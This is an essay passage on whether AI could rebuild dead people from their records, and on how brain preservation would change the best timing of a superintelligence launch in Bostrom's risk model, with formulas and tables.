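Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this idea reconstructive uploading. The records he lists include brain scans, genetic material, audio and video recordings, the person's writings and other people's testimony. He grants that these may seem limited, but thinks a superintelligent AI might work out a good deal from them because human minds are all built in much the same way.

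If the records included a scan detailed enough to trace the brain's wiring, reconstruction would just be delayed emulation. Hospital scans are too coarse to show synapses, so for people like Ruth the AI would have to rely mainly on records of what they said and did.

*Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) gives the most detailed proposal. Turchin calls it plan C, for people who don't live to see ageing cured (plan A) and can't arrange cryonics (plan B). They would record their lives in the background and, every ten years or so, spend time on tests, interviews and self-description. He especially recommends making art, because it is personal and draws on most of the mind at once. For someone already dead, the AI would have only digital traces, belongings and relatives' memories, which Turchin admits are biased. If computers can't be conscious, he suggests, the AI could put the reconstructed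 mind into a brain grown from living neurons.

### Many minds fit the same records

Turchin compares reconstructing a person from records to working out a rule from its results. If a machine prints 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the obvious rule is to square each whole number in turn, which would make the next result 36. But the rule *n*² + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) gives the same first five results, and then 156. Choosing the simplest rule is reasonable when it is much shorter than the list of results.

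Turchin concludes that nobody could recover a brain's wiring from behaviour. He estimates that describing the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 10¹⁶ bytes. Everything a person expresses in 70 years of speech and movement comes to about 2 × 10¹² bytes, or one five-thousandth of that.

He therefore aims only to recover what makes a person recognisable. He cites estimates that conscious memory holds between 0.1 and 6 gigabytes, and guesses that about 10 megabytes of "essential memories" would be enough. He reckons someone could produce roughly that much by describing themselves aloud for 100 full days.

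Even this leaves a large gap. One of his sources puts conscious memory at 125 megabytes, or a billion bits, while an average 10-megabyte record holds 80 million. If every bit of memory could vary independently, that record would be consistent with 2 to the power of 920 million different sets of memories. The number of meaningfully different human minds is far smaller, because people share most of their knowledge and many of the differences would be trivial. But however intelligent an AI is, it can't recover a private memory from a record that would have been the same without that memory.

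Suppose that at 30 Ruth nearly left her husband, changed her mind on the station platform and never told anyone. A woman who had never thought of leaving could have written the same affectionate letters afterwards. The difficulty is then as follows:

1. The records hold only what Ruth expressed and what other people or devices noticed.
2. Women with different private memories and motives could have left exactly the same records.
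3. An AI that builds a mind to match the records might therefore build any of these women.
4. Checking the result against the records again can't show whether it is Ruth, because all of them would pass.

Turchin describes each fact about a person as slicing the set of possible minds. If each yes-or-no fact halved the number of candidates, thirty-three would be enough to pick Ruth out from eight billion people. But to rebuild her, the AI would have to pick her out from everyone who could have lived the same recorded life, including people who never existed.

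He also compares the traces people leave to a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Handwriting, for example, can identify a person without revealing how their brain produces it. Turchin hopes that a superintelligence could work backwards from such traces. The comparison gives that hope little support, though, because a hash is useful for checking a file someone already has, and many files can share the same hash.

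This problem is much smaller for a preserved brain. What happened on the platform presumably changed some of Ruth's synapses, whether or not she ever spoke about it. If preservation kept those changes, a later scan might find them, and scientists could check a faulty emulation against the tissue. Once her brain is gone, the only record of that afternoon is lost. Her DNA wouldn't help, since identical twins have almost the same DNA but different memories.

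### How well interviews predict a person

Researchers have tested how well a language model can imitate a living person, which gives some idea of how much records reveal about someone. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views, which produced about 6,500 words per person. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate the person. Both the person and the model then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

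The model gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time, against 27% for random guessing. When people answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. The study divided 69 by 81 to get its headline result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. But a model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same scale, so two hours of conversation added only 14 points.

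In a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. With the interviews alone, it matched 69.4% of answers, hardly more than in the original study. The two sets of questions may not be identical, but the result suggests that the content of the interviews limits accuracy more than the quality of the model does. When the model also had people's answers to other surveys, accuracy rose by about three points. In games played for real money, none of the simulations built from interviews or surveys predicted a person's choices better than guessing the average choice.

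In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues found much weaker results on new questions. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model with the person on 164 outcomes across 19 studies, with partial credit for near misses.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
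| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

A model with no information about a person can still score high on accuracy, because people are alike in many ways. If nine people in ten like chocolate, a model can be right 90% of the time by always predicting that they do. The correlation is more informative because it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had simulations that also gave higher answers. According to Peng and colleagues, the correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

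Results published this year are mixed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports tests of whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. The models often guessed close to the population average, which kept their errors small even though they had learned little about any individual. The newer simulations by Park and colleagues did pick up something individual. Given both interviews and surveys, they agreed with the real person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%.

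These experiments used far less information than a lifetime of recordings would provide, and a superintelligence would presumably make better use of the information. But more of the same material may not help much. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 24 minutes or so of conversation can reveal most of what a two-hour interview would about someone's opinions, but almost nothing about most days of their life.

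### Answers are not memories

A model can often predict an answer without anything like a memory of the events behind it. In an example from Park and colleagues, a participant mentions being enrolled at a school or college, and the model can infer that this person probably has no supervisor at work, even though the participant never mentions one. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relied on what similar people tend to say.

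A mind could also fail to predict a person's answers and still be that person's. The participants changed about a fifth of their own answers within two weeks and remained the same people.

A person's memories seem harder to imitate than their opinions. In *TwinVoice* (2025), a set of tests for models that imitate particular people, the models did relatively well at reproducing a person's opinions and choice of words, but worse at recalling their memories and matching their tone. *Who are you?* (2026) proposes testing whether a machine can imitate a person more convincingly than the person's friends can. A friend who could imitate someone perfectly over the phone would still not be that person, so passing this test would not show that a machine was the person it imitated.

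Chatbots of the dead already offer this kind of resemblance. One man talks to a "Dadbot" based on his late father. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) think such programs could do some of what people want longer lives for. A program trained on a novelist's work might comfort her family, or finish her last book from her outline. Iglesias and colleagues think it would probably not let her go on having experiences, and those are most of what Ruth missed by dying before the cure.

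### The case for survival

The best argument for counting a close reconstruction as Ruth starts from how much people change anyway. Turchin proposes two standards. Under the strict one, a copy is the same person if it differs from the original by less than people typically change during a night's sleep, which he estimates at roughly 0.1% of their personal information. Under the mild one, the copy may differ as much as someone who has forgotten the past year, as long as she and the people around her would still recognise her. He thinks reconstruction could meet only the mild standard. But a patient who wakes from a coma without her memories of the past year is still the same person, so it seems arbitrary to demand more of a reconstruction.

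Chalmers adds that someone who thinks people can survive a destructive brain scan has little reason to reject reconstruction in principle. If an AI rebuilt Einstein from records and the result worked just as his mind did, they could say that Einstein had woken as if from a long coma. A sceptic would call the result a copy at best, but would usually say the same of an emulation made from his brain. Psychological theories of identity also leave room for survival through reconstruction, because letters and recordings carry some information from the old mental life to the new one.

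### The case against

The comparison with amnesia leaves out the difference between losing memories and acquiring false ones. If a stroke destroyed half of Ruth's memories, the other half would still be hers, but if a reconstruction got only half of them right, the AI would have invented the rest, and the woman who woke up couldn't tell which were which. The AI could leave the gaps empty instead, but then she would know Ruth's life much as a biographer does, because a record such as a wedding video shows what happened but not what Ruth was thinking during the speeches.

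A correct guess wouldn't help much either. Suppose the AI happened to give the new woman an accurate memory of standing on the platform and deciding to stay. Nothing that happened to Ruth that day would have caused that memory. Most psychological theories require some causal link, because otherwise a stranger who imagined Ruth's past correctly by chance would partly continue her life. The letters provide such a link only for what they record.

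Many different minds fit the same records, which also makes the copying problem worse. Two emulations from one scan at least begin with the same memories, but two reconstructions from the same records could remember different pasts. One might remember the platform while the other was sure she had never thought of leaving. At most one of them could be right, and nobody could find out which. Even if only one were built, she might not match the person who died.

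This argument is strong against reconstruction from ordinary records but weaker against reconstruction from far richer ones, such as decades of continuous video and repeated detailed brain scans, because fewer minds would fit them. There may be no sharp point at which a reconstruction becomes good enough, and Parfit's view doesn't require one, because his relation R comes in degrees.

### What this means for the missed cure

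If a close reconstruction counts as survival, dying before the cure only delays the benefits for people who leave good enough records. The same would be true of someone who died in 1900 and left unusually full diaries, so the people who die during a slowdown would no longer be a special group. Whether someone could benefit would depend on how good their records are, and many of the oldest people alive today have left few digital traces.

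If being rebuilt from records doesn't count as survival, anyone who dies without brain preservation misses out on the cure, even if her family is delighted with the reconstruction.

Turchin puts the chance of success at about 1.6%, before allowing for incomplete or lost records. He lists six conditions, including that identity can survive copying and small errors and that a benevolent superintelligence chooses to bring people back, and gives each a 50% chance because nobody knows how likely it is. The figure is close to arbitrary, since splitting one condition into two would halve it. He thinks the true chance is somewhat higher, and compares the choice to that of a condemned prisoner offered a 1% chance of escape. That is a fair reason for a dying person with no other option to keep a diary. But on his estimate, someone who relied on reconstruction would still have about a 98% chance of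 missing the cure.

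## How far preservation would reduce the cost of delay

Rebuilding people from records offers the dying very little, so anyone who wants to reduce what they lose in a slowdown has to look to preserved brains. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors on preservation, proposed this in his August 2026 essay *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*. He argues that gambling on fast AI looks reasonable only because the alternative is certain death, and that the gamble would look much worse if the dying had a credible chance of revival.

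### An alternative to the gamble

Zeleznikow-Johnston starts from Bostrom's comparison of developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He doesn't dispute that people who will otherwise die should accept large risks for a chance of 1,400 more years. But someone who was sure of still being around in fifty years, with or without superintelligence, would have far less reason to take those risks. He is writing for people who care mainly about those now alive. His proposal matters little on the total view, because deaths during a short delay are already a tiny part of what is at stake on that view.

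The Cryonics Society is friendly to the idea in its notice, but calls the essay "speculative commentary, not a research result". That description is fair because the essay doesn't estimate how much preservation would change the best date for launching superintelligence.

Zeleznikow-Johnston also doubts that fear of death drives the heads of the leading AI companies, who are middle-aged and can expect decades more of ordinary life. He thinks money and power are more plausible motives. But "people are dying" is a far easier reason to give in public, and the investor Marc Andreessen has called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If Zeleznikow-Johnston is right about the motives, taking away this excuse could stop the companies only by changing the minds of voters and officials who take it seriously.

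Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend brain preservation on the website for their book. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they list it with gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI as ways to help the sick without building superintelligence. They tell people who would risk everyone's lives for their own immortality to sign up for preservation, because it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would.

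That is true, but the comparison is too easy because a rogue superintelligence offers no chance of survival. The patient's real choice is between a launch now, which might go well, and preservation followed by a safer launch later. Suppose she is about to die, has a 13% chance of revival if AI eventually succeeds (as in the earlier illustration), and the later launch would carry a 5% risk of killing everyone. Preservation would give her about 173 years on average. A launch now with a 20% risk would give her 1,120 years, so she should prefer the launch. If the risk now were 95%, as pessimists like Yudkowsky might put it, the launch would give her only 70 years, and she should choose preservation. So the advice depends on Yudkowsky's forecast of doom at least as much as on the quality of the preservation.

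Zeleznikow-Johnston also finds it odd to believe that superintelligence could give people almost unlimited power over biology but could not restore a well-preserved brain. He thinks emulating such a brain looks considerably easier than reversing ageing in a living body. This is a strong point against anyone who is confident that ageing can be reversed but dismisses revival. However, a patient cured of ageing keeps her memories and is plainly the same person. Preservation saves a patient only if her brain still holds the necessary information and, if she is emulated, only if the emulation is the same person.

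### Bostrom's reply about cryonics

Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss brain preservation, and a reader on LessWrong asked why. Zeleznikow-Johnston complains that the paper sets such scenarios aside as "arcane", but Bostrom's list of arcane topics, which includes aliens, theology and the moral status of digital minds, doesn't mention preservation.

Another commenter found it ironic that the paper's reasoning becomes a good argument for cryonics if the chance that AI kills everyone is replaced with the chance that cryonics fails. The argument is better in that form. Even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, and preserving someone whose heart has already stopped doesn't put her remaining life or anyone else's at risk.

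Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the delay that would be best for people alive today. He thinks there is a decent chance that the technology has been good enough for decades. Yet uptake "remains negligible", and the social obstacles seem formidable to him. He adds that suspension is less attractive because it cuts people off from their social lives.

He may overestimate the technology, since nobody has yet shown that a whole human brain was preserved well enough to trace its wiring. Low uptake could be partly a sensible response to weak evidence, in which case better evidence would raise it. That evidence may come fairly soon. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, the researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved brain expect to succeed within five years.

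### Preservation in the timing model

Neither Bostrom nor Zeleznikow-Johnston works out how much preservation would lengthen the best wait, but the timing model needs only one more quantity to do it. Let *c* be the share of deaths before the launch that someone later undoes. It is the product of three numbers:

- the share of people dying before the launch whose brains are preserved,
- the chance that a preserved person is revived, if the launch succeeds, and
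- the chance that the revived person is the same person.

If doctors preserved half of the people who died, 40% of those preserved could be revived, and each revived person was certain to be the same person who died, *c* would be 20%.

As before, *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one. Let *S* = e^(−*m*₀*t*) be the share of people alive today who live until a launch in *t* years, and *P* = *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*) the risk that the launch kills everyone. Average life expectancy is then

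E(t) = (1 − S) / m₀ + [S + c(1 − S)] × (1 − P) / m₁

The first term is the average number of years people live before the launch. The square brackets contain the share of people who can benefit from it, which is those still alive plus the fraction of the dead who can be revived. The last factor is what a launch is worth to each of them, 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of success. When *c* is zero, this is Bostrom's original formula.

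This example uses his hazard of death of 2.5% a year, a launch risk of 20% today that falls by 10% a year, and *c* = 25%. If the launch comes after 3.2 years, 92.3% of people are still alive. The other 7.7% have died, and a quarter of them, or 1.9% of the total, can be revived. So 94.2% of people stand to gain from a launch with an 85.7% chance of success, which adds about 1,131 years to life expectancy. Including the 3 years people live on average before the launch, the total is 1,134 years.

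To find the best date, one again asks whether a slightly longer wait would help. It does as long as

m₁ + rP × [1 + c(1 − S) / S] > m₀(1 − c)(1 − P)

Preservation changes both sides of this condition. The loss per death on the right is smaller, because only a share 1 − *c* of deaths are final. Safety on the left is worth more, because a failed launch now also takes the future of the people in storage. The change on the right matters much more when the wait is short, since few people have died and entered storage by then.

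The table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, for both Bostrom's hazard and the more realistic 1%.

| Share of deaths later undone | Best wait at a 2.5% hazard | Risk at that launch | Best wait at a 1% hazard | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 years | 18.6% | 8.6 years | 8.1% |
| 10% | 1.6 years | 17.0% | 9.7 years | 7.2% |
| 25% | 3.2 years | 14.3% | 11.7 years | 5.8% |
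| 50% | 7.4 years | 9.2% | 16.3 years | 3.6% |
| 100% | No limit | None | No limit | None |

If preservation undid every death, the risk of dying before the launch would give people no reason to stop waiting. Each year of delay would add a year of ordinary life and make the launch a little safer, and nobody would lose anything by dying in the meantime. People might still want to launch for other reasons, such as impatience for a better life.

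If preservation could undo a tenth of deaths, the best wait would be about a year longer at either hazard rate. If it could undo half, the best wait would be about seven years longer. That makes a large difference to someone who accepts Bostrom's death rate, and a smaller one to someone who already thinks the best wait is over eight years.

For some combinations of risk and progress, preservation doesn't change the best launch date until it works very well. The reader who asked why Bostrom left out preservation thought it absurd to launch immediately when the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year. But at Bostrom's death rate, an immediate launch remains best in that case until preservation undoes roughly half of all deaths. A lower death rate changes that result more easily, since if 1% of people die each year, people should wait 7.6 years even without preservation.

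The model assumes that storage never fails, that nobody is revived unless superintelligence succeeds, and that a catastrophe destroys the people in storage along with everyone else. The first assumption is too optimistic, but the error matters little over a wait of a few years. If storage had a 1% chance of failing each year, someone stored for four years would face a risk of about 4%. This risk grows if revival takes decades longer to develop than cures, and one LessWrong commenter doubted that civilisation could keep such a project safe for that long without a disaster.

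The assumption about revival may be too pessimistic. If scientists could emulate brains without superintelligence, preserved people would not need the launch at all, and the case for hurrying would be weaker still. A commenter thought this likely within 50 years. The neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey estimated that it would happen around 2125, with great uncertainty. The assumption about catastrophe seems right, because a superintelligence that killed everyone alive would be unlikely to keep the dead preserved.

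### How large the share is now

Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) reports that more than 200 people had chosen Alcor and another 200 the Cryonics Institute. About 400 people die worldwide every three and a half minutes. The 400 who chose preservation average about seven a year since James Bedford was preserved in 1967, or one in nine million deaths at today's rate. Even if all of them were sure to wake up as themselves, preserving that share of people would lengthen the best wait in Bostrom's model by about half a minute.

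So the proposal depends on preserving enormously more people, and that alone would not be enough. Suppose doctors preserved half of all people who die, each with the 13% chance of revival used above and a one-in-three chance that the revived person is the same person. About 2% of deaths would be undone, which adds roughly two months to the best wait. If each had a 44% chance of revival, the most optimistic figure in the earlier illustration, and identity posed no problem, 22% of deaths would be undone and the best wait would be 2.8 years. But the 44% figure was for someone who arranges preservation before a planned death, and far fewer than half of all deaths are planned.

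For one person, *c* can be far higher than for the world. Suppose the risk is falling by 10% a year and an 80-year-old would otherwise accept a launch at a risk of about 30%. If she has arranged preservation with a 25% chance of bringing her back, she should wait until the risk is below about 25%. With a 50% chance, she should wait until it is below 18%. She would be less impatient, but would still accept a much higher risk than her grandchildren should. The most realistic way for preservation to matter soon is probably that a few thousand old and influential people with good arrangements might care less about speed.

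### Who would be left out

Preservation could make a slowdown less fair if the people who decide about AI have a good chance of revival but most of the people who die during the delay have none. The model doesn't capture this because it uses only an average chance. When *c* is 25%, everyone might have a one-in-four chance of revival, or a quarter of people might be certain of it and the rest have no chance. In the second case, the quarter certain of revival would have no mortality-based reason to stop waiting, while the others would still want a launch after about eight months. A compromise wait of 3.2 years would suit neither group.

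The number of people preserved would depend partly on the price. At the $28,000 that a provider in Oregon charged for a procedure similar to aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, preserving all 62 million people who die in a year would cost about $1.7 trillion. Prices would surely fall at that scale, but many poor countries cannot yet give everyone even basic medicines. Storing fixed brains in fluid would cost far less but might preserve less of what revival would require.

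How much preservation could help would also depend on the cause of death. Even a free service would usually miss people who die suddenly, as Ruth did, and could do little for people with advanced dementia. A young man killed in a motorcycle crash loses more years of life than almost anyone and is among the hardest people to preserve.

A government that wanted to make a slowdown fairer could therefore do a great deal without preserving anyone, by preventing deaths from heart disease, infections and accidents during the delay so that more people lived until the launch. A child who survives malaria in 2027 will very probably be alive in 2035, without being scanned and without any doubt about whether a revived person would be the same person. Malaria medicines can save a life for a few thousand dollars, while preservation at $28,000 per person with a 13% chance of revival would cost about $215,000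 per person revived, not counting the revival itself.

### What revived people would still have lost

The formula gives a revived person the same 1,400 years as someone who never died, which overstates the benefit. Someone revived after 30 years has missed her children's middle age and perhaps her husband's death, and her family has grieved for her and lived those years without her. If the years after revival were worth only 80% as much to her as those of an unbroken life, the benefit would be a fifth smaller. A 30-year gap might come to seem short to someone with 1,400 years ahead, but only if the people she loved were still there when she was revived. So preserving whole families would be worth more than preserving the same number of strangers.

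Preservation could also make avoidable deaths seem acceptable. A minister who believes that preserved patients can be revived may find it easier to close a hospital ward or extend a pause on AI for another year. Officials who had promised revival would have a reason to avoid finding out whether it works.

The timing model gives a rough estimate of the harm from misjudging preservation. Suppose a government waits 7.4 years because it believes preservation will undo half of all deaths, but preservation undoes none. At Bostrom's hazard, people alive today lose about 57 years of life expectancy compared with launching at the best time. If preservation would have undone half of all deaths, but the government ignores it and launches after eight months, they lose about 41 years. Since the losses are similar in size, it would be unwise either to assume that preservation works or to ignore it. But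 the first error falls entirely on people who died during the extra wait, some of whom may have agreed to it because they were promised that preservation would work.

People in storage would also have no say in when AI is launched. Bostrom notes that if the people who control the launch always belong to a group that prefers to wait, each new generation of them may postpone it again. Good preservation would make that more likely, because the old and the sick, who now have the strongest reason to object to delay, would have less reason to do so. But if a pause became permanent and ordinary science never learned to revive the people in storage, they would lose everything that preservation was meant to save.

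### Medicine that arrives before superintelligence

Bostrom thinks longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait more than cryonics would. The two work similarly in the timing model, since preservation makes fewer deaths final and medicine makes deaths rarer. If treatments halved the death rate tomorrow, the best wait in the example with a 20% risk would rise from eight months to 6.6 years, close to the 7.4 years for preservation that undid half of all deaths.

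But people who take the medicine stay awake, keep their families and remain themselves. The medicine helps them even if nobody launches superintelligence. It would also spread more easily, because most people already take pills and very few arrange to have their brains preserved. Bostrom grants that expensive treatments would be slow to reach the whole world.

The treatments might justify a delay before they are ready. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch, until safety work had made the risk very small. The death rate would stay at today's level for five years and fall to about a tenth of it for the other 45, so about as many people would die during the wait as now die in nine and a half years.

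He doesn't expect this soon, because progress on ageing has been slow and new treatments need long clinical trials, then years to reach enough people to change the world's death rate. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed this up, which gives him another reason to want any pause to come late, when such systems already exist. Zeleznikow-Johnston could say the same of preservation, since better AI would help trace the wiring of preserved brains and show which methods work.

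A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough against ageing is. The paper models the speed of safety work in great detail but treats such a breakthrough only as a variation on the main results. The objection is a good one, because the tables that favour an early launch are calculated without an earlier breakthrough or preservation. Even a modest chance of either is a reason to revise the best launch date as evidence comes in.

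Neither would protect people from a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order while they waited. Bostrom points out that such a disaster would be devastating for people alive today even if humanity later recovered, and it could also cut off the supplies that keep preserved brains cold. If people could be safe individually and collectively, he thinks, their own interests would favour developing AI much more slowly and with much less risk.
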